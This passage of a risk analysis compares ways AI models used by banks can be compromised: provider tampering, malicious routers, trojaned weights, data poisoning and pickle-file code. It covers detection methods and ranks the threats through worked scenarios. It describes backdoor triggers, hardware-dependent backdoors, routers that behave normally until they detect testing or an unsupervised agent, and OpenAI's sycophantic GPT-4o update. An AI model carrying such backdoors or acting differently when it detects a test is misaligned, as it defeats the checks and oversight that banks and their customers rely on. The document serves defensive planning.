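The method also could not have detected altered answers, because a canary reveals only that someone has read a prompt, and the test doesn't check the model's replies. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that nobody altered any.

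An intruder gained deeper access at another provider, NEAR AI. According to the company's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder used a flaw in SGLang, the software that runs NEAR AI's models, to run code on one of its servers. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them. NEAR AI didn't report any changed answers, but someone who can run code on the machine that produces the answers could probably change them.

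Outsiders can also get customers' prompts from stored copies. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Together AI, a hosting company, had saved samples of customers' requests in June and July for software testing. One of its AI coding agents then published the password to these samples, and an outsider downloaded them. Together AI disclosed the leak on 21 November.

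### Who else can change the answer on the way

A request may pass through other companies on its way to the provider, and those companies can alter it too. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it couldn't identify. One router, a service that forwards requests, sent some of its traffic through a marketplace without telling customers. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Their purpose is unknown, but 1,000 tokens is enough for a page or two of instructions.

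VPN Central's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* describes a study that found nine routers, one paid and eight free, altering models' replies. The routers inserted malicious code into tool calls, the commands a model issues to take actions. For example, if a model told the customer's computer to install a well-known software package, the router could replace it with one that the attacker controlled.

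Some routers in the study behaved normally for the first 50 requests, or until they detected an AI agent working without supervision. A bank that tested one with twenty questions would have found nothing wrong. The malicious routers were mostly free services, which a bank is unlikely to choose for loan applications, although an employee might use one to test an idea.

### What accidents suggest about subtle changes

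Few cases of deliberate tampering with answers are public, so the best clues about how long a less obvious change could last come from accidents such as the two below.

The first was the overly flattering GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update on 25 April 2025 led the model to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, so it recognised the problem within three days.

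Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations and a limited trial with users looked good, according to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt slightly off". OpenAI gave their impressions too little weight. A provider looking for tampering could make the same mistake if it relied on scores that don't measure the behaviour an attacker has changed.

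Three days is probably too short an estimate for a business service. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, many of them in open conversation, where a change of personality is obvious. Far fewer people read the summaries at the fifteen banks, and the format leaves the model little room to show a personality.

The second accident was harder to trace. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made its Claude models worse. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different job. Another corrupted the choice of words on some machines, and the third came from a flaw in the software that translates programs for Google's chips. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so no single cause was apparent from users' reports.

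An unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, dates the routing fault to 5 August. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic released the first fixes on 2–4 September, within days of the peak, after the fault had lasted more than three weeks at the low rate. But two other faults had begun by then, so the higher rate may not be the only reason Anthropic found the problem when it did.

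| Case | Cause | Could first do harm | Latest date for detection | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's instructions (xAI) | Unauthorised change | 14 May 2025 | Same day | Hours |
| Flattering GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Accident | 25 April 2025 | 28 April, when rollback began | 3 days |
| Misrouted requests (Anthropic) | Accident | 5 August 2025 | 2–4 September, with the first fixes | About 4 weeks |
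| Earliest stolen prompts (Dragos) | Theft | Mid-July 2026 | 19 November, when Dragos published | About 4 months |

An attacker who wanted to stay hidden could affect only a few requests and vary the errors, which made the Anthropic fault hard to find. An insider may also steer colleagues away from the cause, whereas well-meaning staff report accidents. A few weeks therefore seems a reasonable minimum for how long tampering that spoils an occasional loan summary would go unnoticed. A mild, steady tilt could last for months, as with poisoned data.

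### Testing with fixed questions

A bank can't inspect the model, but it can keep asking it questions it already knows the answers to. It might set aside several hundred old applications with missed payments, send them to the service every week and check that each summary mentions the missed payments.

The number of test questions the bank needs depends on how often the fault occurs. If tampering affects a share p of requests at random, the chance that none of n test questions encounters it is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.8%, the initial rate of Anthropic's routing fault, 100 questions would all miss it 45% of the time, and the bank would need about 370 to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. At the fault's peak rate of 16%, the bank would need 18 questions for the same chance.

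Staff who see a fault once may not recognise it as tampering, because an untampered model also makes mistakes. Suppose the untampered model omits a missed payment from 2% of summaries and tampering raises that to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the common 5% significance threshold, the bank would need about 590 summaries from before the change and 590 from after it. At that threshold, it should also expect a false alarm in about one of every twenty tests when nothing has changed, so a bank that tests every night would get one or two a month.

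Testing with fixed questions reveals only the faults those questions trigger, so it can miss an instruction tied to one broker's name, just as it can miss a backdoor.

### Comparing the answers statistically

Another kind of test checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, without assessing which answers are right. The bank can't just compare the texts word for word, because most services choose words partly at random, so even an uncompromised model may answer the same question differently each time.

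Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the hosted service, using the same prompts. A formula then scores how similar any two answers are. If x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, and k is the similarity score, the test estimates:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

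If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, and the result will be close to zero. To decide whether a larger result could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and see how often the groups differ as much as the original sets did.

Gao and colleagues found that the best version of the test, with about ten answers per prompt, had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the changes they tried. In summer 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released.

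Those eleven results don't prove tampering. A provider may store the weights less precisely to save money or run them on different software, and either can change the answers. The test shows only that something differs, so the bank still has to find out why.

In the forty-bank example, a trusted copy is available for comparison because the other twenty-five banks downloaded the same weights that the hosted model uses. When a model's weights are private, the bank can compare new answers only with its own record of earlier ones. If the tampering began before the record did, the comparison will show no change.

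*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on text worked poorly when a provider made a subtle change or switched models for just some requests. Log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next words, contain more information, but many services don't reveal them. Where they are available, testing can be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) showed that requesting one token of output at a time was enough to detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

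These tests would probably detect a general change in the model more reliably than an instruction that affects only certain applications. To detect such an instruction, the bank's prompts have to include the kind of case the attacker has targeted. They should also look like ordinary work and come from the bank's normal account, because an attacker who can recognise a test can send it to the sound model.

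A provider can also run the model in a protected part of a chip that produces a signed record of the software it loaded, a process called attestation. Cai and colleagues discuss attestation as a possible defense against hidden substitutions. It would not catch every kind of tampering, because approved software can contain a flaw. NEAR AI used this kind of protection, but the intruder could still have observed requests running in its confidential mode.

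Canaries can detect theft that these comparisons miss. A bank could put a fake key or web link in some of its test applications and watch for anyone using it. In the Dragos study, thieves tested some keys within hours, but one link didn't surface in a workplace chat until 24 days after the researchers sent it. An unused canary is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has read the prompt. OpenRouter is adapting the Dragos method to run such tests continuously, which may help banks that can't build their own.

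### Rollback can be quick

A provider that has kept its earlier system prompt or model can direct new requests back to it. Customers don't have to install anything, so one repair reaches all of them, as the tampering did. xAI reversed the Grok change on the day users noticed it. OpenAI began its rollback on 28 April, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that it was complete for free users by 29 April and due to reach paying users later that day.

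How quickly a service can be repaired depends on knowing which part to restore. Anthropic continued making repairs until 18 September, about two weeks after its first fixes, because it had to trace several faults across different kinds of hardware. If the flaw is in the underlying software, there may be no recent sound version to go back to.

Restoring the old version doesn't remove an intruder, who could make the same change again. The provider also has to clean up its systems, as Hugging Face did after its breach. NEAR AI replaced affected credentials and fixed the flaw in its server software before it restored access. If the culprit is an employee, the provider has to change who can approve a new prompt. After the Grok incident, xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

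### Customers still depend on the provider's word

After a rollback, each bank needs to know when the tampering began, when it ended and which of its requests were affected. Investigators can study a suspect downloaded model for as long as they like, but on a hosted service the altered prompt or model may be gone within minutes unless the provider saves a copy. Only the provider can say what ran at a given time.

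The Grok case shows how limited that information can be. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it explained the incident. It didn't say who had made the change or publish the exact wording, and someone deleted many of the affected replies. Even the claim that the change was unauthorised comes only from xAI. Grok's reply to one user attributed the change to a rogue employee, but a chatbot's output isn't reliable evidence of events inside the company and can include invented explanations.

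xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the incident, which gave outsiders something to check. In July 2025, however, Willison found a gap. xAI had blamed some antisemitic replies on a particular line in Grok's instructions, and that line didn't appear in the history of published prompts. xAI updated the public copy by hand, so it could differ from what the service was running. A published prompt is useful evidence only if the provider's systems update it automatically with each change.

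Customers of the breached providers have a similar problem. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by 1 December OpenRouter still hadn't named the three providers it had removed. It had notified the customers it considered affected, but a bank that received no notice couldn't check that judgement.

Privacy settings can make the review harder. If a provider deletes every prompt and answer, it can't later search them for altered summaries, and the bank's own records may be the only evidence. For each application, the bank would need to keep the full text it sent, the summary it received, the time and the model version named in the reply. It could then send the same applications to the restored service and compare the results, starting with loans approved during the period the provider gives. It should also check a sample from the weeks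 before, in case the provider has the start date wrong.

A rollback can't recover stolen prompts. If an attacker copied the applications, the bank may have to tell applicants what the attacker could have read, even though every summary was accurate. The bank also has to replace any passwords or access keys that its staff or software included in the prompts.

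## How do the four compare, and when does the ranking change?

The table below compares the four vectors on reach, loudness, time to detect and remediation. The label in each cell shows the main basis for that entry. "Incidents" means real cases, "experiments" means tests on models that researchers compromised themselves, and "judgement" means reasoning from how the vector works.

| Vector | Reach | Loudness | Time to detect | Remediation |
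|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the model file | Usually a few organisations per upload, more if an attacker takes over a trusted repository (*incidents*, *judgement*) | Quiet when it steals (*incidents*), loud if it encrypts or wipes disks (*judgement*) | A day to two weeks in the known cases (*incidents*) | Rebuild computers and replace credentials, then download a clean copy (*incidents*) |
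| Trojaned weights | Everyone who runs the model (*judgement*), plus users of some models built from it (*experiments*) | Very quiet, since the model behaves normally without the trigger (*experiments*) | Probably months (*judgement*) | Replace the model and its descendants, because cleaning is unreliable (*experiments*) |
| Data poisoning | Possibly several developers' models and all their users (*judgement*) | Quiet, though a bias without a trigger shows up more often (*experiments*) | Probably months after release (*judgement*) | Find the documents, retrain each model and replace every copy (*judgement*) |
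| Provider-side tampering | Every customer of the altered service at once (*incidents*) | Anything from public uproar to no sign at all (*incidents*) | Hours if loud (*incidents*), weeks or months if subtle (*judgement*) | Restore the earlier version within hours or days, then remove any intruder (*incidents*) |

All eight cells for malicious code and provider-side tampering are based at least partly on real cases. None of the cells for trojaned weights or data poisoning are, although those two could affect decisions for the longest time. A planner can cite Grok to defend an estimate of "hours" for an obvious failure in a hosted model, but there is no known case of a bank running trojaned weights for six months.

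Provider-side tampering is the quickest to reverse, but it leaves customers with the least to examine. Data poisoning is the only one of the four that may also have affected the model a bank switches to.

### Counting wrong decisions at forty banks

Take a new sector of forty banks, separate from the loan example. Each uses a model to screen 100,000 payments a day for signs of fraud. Twenty-four call one hosted model, ten run one open-weight model as its developer published it, and six run versions of that open-weight model that they have fine-tuned. A wrong decision here is one that the compromise causes, such as clearing a payment that a sound model would have stopped. The total is:

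wrong decisions = banks reached × payments a day × share affected × days until containment

The days run from when the compromise becomes active until the harm stops, so they include the time to detect it and the time to switch the model off. All inputs in this table are invented.

| Scenario | Banks reached | Share of payments affected | Time until containment | Wrong decisions | Payments screened in that time |
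|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data in both models | 40 | 0.1% | 90 days | 360,000 | 360 million |
| Quiet hosted tampering | 24 | 0.1% | 60 days | 144,000 | 144 million |
| Loud hosted tampering | 24 | 5% | 6 hours | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| Trojaned weights | 16 | 1 in 100,000 | 180 days | 2,880 | 288 million |
| Malicious code | 3 | Perhaps none | Not applicable | Perhaps 0 | Not applicable |

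Poisoned data causes 125 times as many wrong decisions as trojaned weights, even though the trojaned model runs for twice as long. The backdoor affects only one payment per bank per day.

The order is different in the last column, which shows how many payments the banks would have to recheck if nobody could tell which ones the compromise had affected. Without knowing the trigger, the sixteen banks with trojaned weights would search 288 million payments for 2,880 bad ones. Once investigators know the trigger, each bank can pull out the few payments that contain it. Finding the trigger could therefore save far more work than switching the model off a week earlier.

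Malicious code scores zero because the formula counts only wrong decisions, and the model's answers may still be good. But three banks have an intruder in their networks who may be able to read customer records or reach the payment system. An exercise that ranked threats by wrong decisions alone would therefore leave out the vector with the most real cases.

### Which inputs reverse the ranking?

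Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others.

| Change | New total | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger appears in 1 payment in 800 | 360,000 | Trojaned weights tie with poisoned data |
| Loud tampering lasts 3 days | 360,000 | Loud tampering ties with poisoned data |
| Poisoned data reaches only the open-weight model | 144,000 | Poisoned data ties with quiet tampering |
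| The banks contain the poisoned models in 30 days | 120,000 | Poisoned data falls below quiet tampering |
| Fine-tuning removes the backdoor at all six banks | 1,800 | None |

Loud tampering is especially sensitive to delay, because every extra hour adds 5,000 wrong decisions. If the fault began on a Friday evening and nobody with authority to switch the model off was available until Monday, the harm could rival that of three months of poisoned data.

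Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning matters much less. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that common backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that a backdoor triggered by input length still worked about 40% of the time after training on an unrelated task. The affected model did that task about as well as one built from a clean base (91.55% accuracy against 91.68%), so its new owner would have had no warning.

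An attacker can also make a backdoor more likely to survive later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes a method that strengthens the backdoor before release and adjusts the model so that ordinary training counteracts it less. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the attack's success rate after clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74%. At the six banks, 20% would mean 216 wrong decisions and 74% about 800, on top of 1,800 at the ten banks that run the original model. The total can't exceed 2,880, so trojaned weights still rank below the other three scenarios.

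The share of payments affected and the time until containment are also linked, because people notice frequent errors sooner. Suppose each bank's model misjudges 1% of its payments, or 1,000 a day, even when it hasn't been compromised. Loud tampering would raise that to about 6,000, and customers would probably complain the same day. Poisoned data would raise it to 1,100. A bank could distinguish that rise from ordinary variation within a few days if it knew the right answer for every payment, but it may learn of a fraud only weeks later, when a customer reports it. Trojaned weights would raise the count to 1,001, a change too small to detect in daily totals. An exercise that makes the trigger 125 times as common would therefore also need to shorten the 180 days until containment.

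Regular testing might shorten the 60 days of undetected hosted tampering, though probably not by much. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a service sometimes answers with a different model from the one it advertises. The tester runs a trusted copy of the advertised model, measures how unlikely that copy would be to give each reply, and counts the replies that stand out. The method first adjusts for settings that differ between honest providers and could cause false alarms.

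With 200 replies, which cost less than 16 cents, the test had at least a 69% chance in 13 of 16 settings of detecting a provider that substituted another model for 10% of requests. It wrongly flagged honest services no more than 7% of the time. However, when replies were of normal length, it never detected a provider that substituted an older release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, for 10% of requests.

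In the quiet scenario, one payment in 1,000 goes wrong. A batch of 200 test payments would have an 18% chance of including at least one of these errors. Even if it did, a single altered decision might not look like another model's work.

The formula also assigns the same cost to every wrong decision. An attacker who has trojaned the weights can choose which payments get through, while poisoned data spreads errors over ordinary business. Trojaned weights would cause the greater loss if their wrong decisions cost, on average, more than 125 times as much as those caused by poisoned data. A £50,000 theft would easily cost more than 125 times as much as a £100 payment arriving a day late.

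The European Central Bank (ECB) distinguishes operational, financial and confidence channels through which cyber incidents spread between institutions. Loud tampering could do the most damage through lost confidence, rather than through individual payments, if customers learn that two dozen banks have started blocking payments on the same morning.

### Two ordinary software failures for scale

Ordinary software has failed across many organisations both loudly and quietly, which gives planners something real to compare with the invented times.

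The loud case began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to Windows computers running its software, crashing those that received it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) says the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

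Withdrawing the update didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Although everyone could see the failure within minutes, it took ten days, until 29 July, for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors to be back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). A provider restoring a hosted model would avoid most of that delay because its customers' computers would still work. However, the banks would have to sort out the payments the model had wrongly blocked or cleared.

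If the banks contained loud tampering in 78 minutes instead of six hours, the formula would give 6,500 wrong decisions instead of 30,000. Six hours is a more reasonable assumption, because a wrong answer on one payment in twenty is less obvious than a computer that won't start. Six hours is also about the shortest time in which Grok's users could have noticed the altered replies.

The faulty CrowdStrike update reached so many machines at once partly because customers couldn't delay it. They could choose to stay one or two versions behind on CrowdStrike's main software, but that setting didn't cover configuration updates. A bank that fixes its hosted model to a named version should check for the same gap, since the provider might still be able to change the system prompt or filters. CrowdStrike later promised to release configuration updates in stages and give customers more control over when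 they arrive.

SolarWinds is the quiet case. Its Orion software helps organisations monitor their networks. Russian intelligence officers broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Cybersecurity* (2022). They practised by adding test code to an October 2019 release. SolarWinds says the hidden program went into releases starting on 20 February 2020, and that the attackers, still undetected, removed it from the company's systems in June.

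In November 2020 the security company FireEye detected an intruder in its own network, and it later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) dates the US government's emergency directive to 13 December. The directive came nearly ten months after the first release with the hidden program.

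This suggests that 180 days is a low estimate for trojaned weights. Using the SolarWinds delay of 297 days instead would raise the total to about 4,750 wrong decisions, which still ranks below loud tampering. A backdoor in a model might last even longer, because analysts who suspect one can't read the model's weights the way they could read Orion's code.

SolarWinds also shows that reach can greatly overstate harm. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. Anne Neuberger, then the White House's cybersecurity chief, said that nine federal agencies and about 100 companies were known to be compromised, according to HSToday's *Neuberger*. That is fewer than one in 150 of those customers. The trojaned-weights scenario assumes that the attacker uses the trigger at all sixteen banks. An attacker who used it at only two would cause 360 wrong decisions.

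Repair was drastic for the few organisations that the intruders did pursue. In May 2021, five months after the emergency directive, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, which told federal agencies in that position to expect three to five days without an internet connection. They also had to rebuild affected systems and reset their passwords in a set order.

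If the three banks with malicious code had to disconnect for as long, and had no other way to handle payments, they would delay 900,000 to 1.5 million of them. The malicious code scenario, which has zero wrong decisions, would then disrupt more payments than any other in the table.

### Attacks that belong in more than one row

An attacker can combine two vectors. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a method called Sleepy Pickle, in which code in a pickle file alters the model as the computer loads it. The altered model exists only in memory, so comparing the weights on disk with the originals would show no difference. Trail of Bits used this method to make an older language model claim that drinking bleach cures flu, while leaving its other knowledge intact. The code first checked the computer's time zone, and an attacker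 could use such a check to limit the harm to one region.

Sleepy Pickle enters a bank as malicious code and then behaves like trojaned weights. A file scanner may find the code, which gives defenders a chance they would not have with ordinary trojaned weights. The bank would still need to review old decisions as well as the computer. The code can also sit in a different pickle file that someone loads alongside the model, so the model's own file would match the developer's hash but the model would still give altered answers.

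Scanners may not catch malicious code in a model file. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* introduced a tool that permits only functions on an approved list. In the company's test, it stopped every malicious file and passed 99% of clean ones, but Fickling did much worse in the SafePickle comparison. Trail of Bits made its malicious files by adding code to clean ones, which may not represent what attackers upload, and the two tests may have used different versions or settings. A related attack, which Trail of Bits calls Sticky Pickle, copies itself into later versions of the model. If a bank fine-tuned an infected model and saved the result, it couldn't safely go back to that saved copy.

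The poisoned chat template is another hybrid, since it can corrupt answers without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) considers a broader version, in which an attacker republishes a sound model with altered code around it. Three of the malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 used a template to break into computers. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a false instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This was dangerous because the model had permission to run commands.

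Trojaned weights can do the same without relying on a template. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes weights that make an agent secretly send data out of a network. The backdoor in the persistency experiments made a coding agent upload a file of credentials. A bank with trojaned weights can leave its computers as they are if the model only labels payments. If the model works as an agent, the bank also has to search for stolen credentials and may have to rebuild machines, so remediation becomes more like that for malicious code.

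A provider can also serve a trojaned open-weight model without knowing it, and its customers may not realise that the service uses an open-weight model. In March 2026 the software company Cursor released a coding model, Composer 2, without saying that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, and The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) also reports the link. Neither article suggests that Kimi contains a backdoor, but the case shows that hosted customers and downloaders can depend on the same weights without knowing it.

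If the hosted model in the forty-bank sector came from the same trojaned open-weight model, the backdoor could reach all forty banks and cause 7,200 wrong decisions instead of 2,880. The twenty-four banks using the hosted model couldn't examine the model file, but they could all get a replacement as soon as the provider installed one. But the provider might have no sound earlier version to restore if every version it had served came from the same source.

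Even banks with identical files may not have the same problem. In November 2026 the security company CertiK demonstrated a backdoor that depends on the computer running the model, according to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026). Some computers round very small numbers to zero, while others keep them. Doubling 2⁻¹³⁰, for example, gave zero on an Apple computer and 2⁻¹²⁹ on a server with an NVIDIA chip. CertiK trained a model to behave differently depending on whether such a number was rounded to zero. Given the same greeting, the model replied politely on the server, but an agent on the Apple computer opened the Calculator program.

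A matching hash proves that two banks have the same weights, but not that the weights behave the same way on both banks' machines. If one of the sixteen banks tested the model and found nothing, the others would need to know what hardware and software it had used. A hub or regulator that tested models only on NVIDIA servers could approve this model.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) draws the categories differently. It groups poisoned training data with trojaned weights as model manipulation, and puts altered templates in the same category as file and format flaws. This grouping works well for choosing technical checks but is less useful for planning a response, because the banks need to know whether an honest developer can help them.

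### Should an exercise vary the effects and ignore the causes?

A planner might reasonably object that players need to practise coping with the results, whatever caused them. Guidance from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) gives this view some support. The PRA tells firms to assume in their tests that a disruption has occurred, and to concentrate on response and recovery instead of prevention. Protecht, which sells risk-management software, describes scenarios in which planners remove a resource regardless of why it failed. This quickly shows which services depend on it.

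The approach also prepares banks for causes nobody has thought of, and the mixed attacks suggest that any list of causes will have gaps. A payments team that practises working without its model for two days will be better prepared for all four vectors.

But the right response to a given effect often depends on its cause. Suppose a bank learns that its model has been clearing one payment in 1,000 that it should have stopped:

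- If someone altered the hosted service, only the provider can repair it. The bank should ask the provider to save the altered version before restoring the old one, since otherwise the best evidence may disappear.
- If the bank downloaded trojaned weights, it can keep the file and test it, but it shouldn't rely on the publisher for a clean copy.
- If the developer trained on poisoned data, the bank should ask it to search its training records, and shouldn't assume that another developer's model is safe.
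- If code altered the weights during loading, the changed weights exist only in the computer's memory. Restarting the machine, a common first remedy, would erase them and then run the same code again.

If the organizers told participants only that the model was giving wrong answers, then supplied a clean replacement an hour later, the exercise would test none of these choices.

The two software failures also show that the response depends on the cause. On 19 July 2024, owners of crashed computers had to work around a faulty update. If malware had caused the same crashes, they would also have had to look for an intruder and replace stolen credentials. In the SolarWinds case, CISA warned that fixing individual machines or accounts would probably not remove an intruder who had gained administrators' credentials. GAO found that agencies had kept different amounts of data, which limited the evidence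 investigators could collect, and that sharing information was often slow and difficult.

With a hosted model, useful evidence may exist only if the provider arranged beforehand to keep it. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes that the provider commit to a record of the model's internal activity for each reply before it knows which replies a customer will check. That would make it harder to send the checks to a sound model and everyone else's requests to a substitute, but a bank can't create such a record after a crisis has started.

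Financial regulators also consider causes. The PRA's *Scenario Testing* requires firms to consider adverse circumstances "of varying nature, severity and duration". One aim of the Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test was to explore how quickly firms could identify the nature of a disruption, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. The 2024 test considered suspected as well as confirmed attacks, as A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) notes. For 2026 the Bank chose a disruption at a cloud provider and other outside suppliers, and its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* says findings are due in summer 2027.

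The objection holds for a narrow test. If organisers only want to know whether banks can screen payments by hand for two days, the cause adds nothing and may distract the players. But if the banks have to decide which supplier to call, which payments to reopen or when to trust the model again, the script must include a cause they can find.

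## What did past exercises with compromised models script, and what did they find?

Organisers in the United States and France have written exercises in which players find out why a model went wrong. The US agency CISA ran one in June 2024 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry, and later held a second exercise on AI incidents. The French agency ANSSI ran one on 11 February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris. All three were tabletop exercises, in which players talk through a crisis instead of operating real systems.

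### The US exercise of June 2024

The first US exercise lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, according to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024). In the scenario, hackers get around an AI tool that an organisation has customised to defend its email. The organisers split the exercise into three modules and kept some government participants out at first, which probably made the companies think about when to call the government in.

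CISA's published scenario document covers three weeks at the organisation. Phishing, or fraudulent email, increases on day 4, and on day 5 the email filter turns out to be the source. A poisoned public dataset is discovered on day 8. On day 9 the players learn that a downloaded model runs malicious code, and the board gets a briefing on day 21.

The script therefore combines two vectors that need different repairs. Players who stopped investigating on day 8 might replace the filter and think they had finished, even though the malicious code could already have let an intruder into their computers.

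It also gives them an obvious first clue, because employees can see extra phishing in their inboxes. A filter with a backdoor that let through only one sender's emails might cause no noticeable increase.

### The second US exercise

In both exercises, CISA wanted to learn how companies respond to a multistage AI incident, what information they can share and where their plans need work, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for working together on such incidents.

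In September 2025 CISA's page offered only the first scenario, so it is unclear which kind of compromise the second group faced. The page also gives no results for either exercise, such as how long players took to share a warning. CISA said it would put the lessons into the playbook.

### The ANSSI exercise

ANSSI published much more about its exercise, including the full script. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports that 200 professionals of 20 nationalities, from 70 companies, took part, along with 50 facilitators and observers. An annex lists 250 participants, apparently the sum of the two groups. ANSSI spread AI specialists, security specialists and crisis managers across several crisis cells. Each cell had two facilitators, one who knew crisis management and one who knew AI security.

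The story centres on NeuralForge, a fictional AI supplier. Its products are Alfred, an open-source office assistant that can summarise and send emails, and a private model that monitors security cameras at an airport. A briefing for facilitators, also called *AI & Cyber* (2025), explains that before play begins, an attacker working for a state has broken into NeuralForge and poisoned its training data. This counts as data poisoning rather than trojaned weights because NeuralForge trains the models in good faith.

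Players knew none of this at the start. ANSSI's *Situation Information file & guiding questions* gives the injects in order, and the main ones were:

| Time of play | Day in the story | What the players learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2:40 pm | 1 | A researcher has found that attackers can make Alfred leak data |
| 3:00 pm | 2 | French, German and US agencies have issued an alert about Alfred |
| 3:10 pm | 2 | Attackers have used the flaw against NovaTrade Capital, a trading company |
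| 3:25 pm | 3 | NovaTrade's employees have received a demand for money |
| 3:50 pm | 4 | The attackers have published some of the stolen data |
| 4:00 pm | 5 | The airport says it doesn't use Alfred |
| 4:15 pm | 6 | The airport's video system is raising too many false alarms |
| 4:25 pm | 6 | The system has detected armed people who weren't there and ordered an evacuation |
| 4:30 pm | 6 | Staff have spotted people on camera holding up strange symbols |
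| 4:40 pm | 6 | NeuralForge has traced both products' problems to a poisoned dataset |

The symbol was the trigger that made the model report armed people, and the attacker had hired people to hold it up in front of the cameras. The airport had also authorized the system to order an evacuation by itself, so the false report led to a public emergency without anyone approving it.

In the day 5 inject, the airport's statement is true but falsely reassuring, because both products learned from poisoned data. A list of the models an organisation uses would have led to the same mistake. The airport would have needed to know which datasets its supplier had used, which is one reason the G7's ingredient list has entries for datasets as well as models.

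However, the link between the two products is hard to believe. In the script, one poisoned dataset caused an email assistant to obey a hidden sequence of text and a video model to react to a symbol. The script doesn't explain why a supplier would train such different models on the same data.

The schedule also left players only about 20 minutes to discuss the poisoning. For the first 90 minutes, they dealt with stolen data and blackmail, much as they might in an ordinary cyber exercise. They thought the cause was prompt injection, or instructions hidden in text that a model reads. They first heard about poisoned data at 4:40 pm, and the facilitators' timetable ended at 5:00 pm.

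### How quickly the scripts reach the cause

In the US script, the poisoned dataset is discovered four days after the increase in phishing, and the malicious code is discovered a day later. In the French script, the airport's false alarms and NeuralForge's explanation fall on the same day, 25 minutes apart in real time. The clock times printed for that day are out of order, so the exact interval in the story is unclear.

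Five days is consistent with the malicious code cases with known dates, in which security researchers found the code within about two weeks. An organisation that had to find the code by itself might take much longer.

The scripted dates for data poisoning have less support, because there are no real cases to compare them with and only a rough estimate of months for a quiet attack. That estimate also measures a different period, since it starts when the model can first do harm, while the scripts start with a visible problem. The attacker in the French exercise poisoned the model during what the briefing calls "concealed time". ANSSI gives no length for that period, so nobody can calculate the full time to detection.

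An airport that evacuates its passengers for no reason will certainly check its video system that day, but it is much less likely to learn so soon that someone poisoned the training data. The supplier would have to rule out an ordinary fault, search its data for a pattern and show that the pattern caused the false alarms. ANSSI made this easier by having staff notice the symbols. Once NeuralForge knew the trigger, it could test the model straight away. If the attacker had used a less noticeable trigger, such as a common type of bag, investigators might not have known what to look for.

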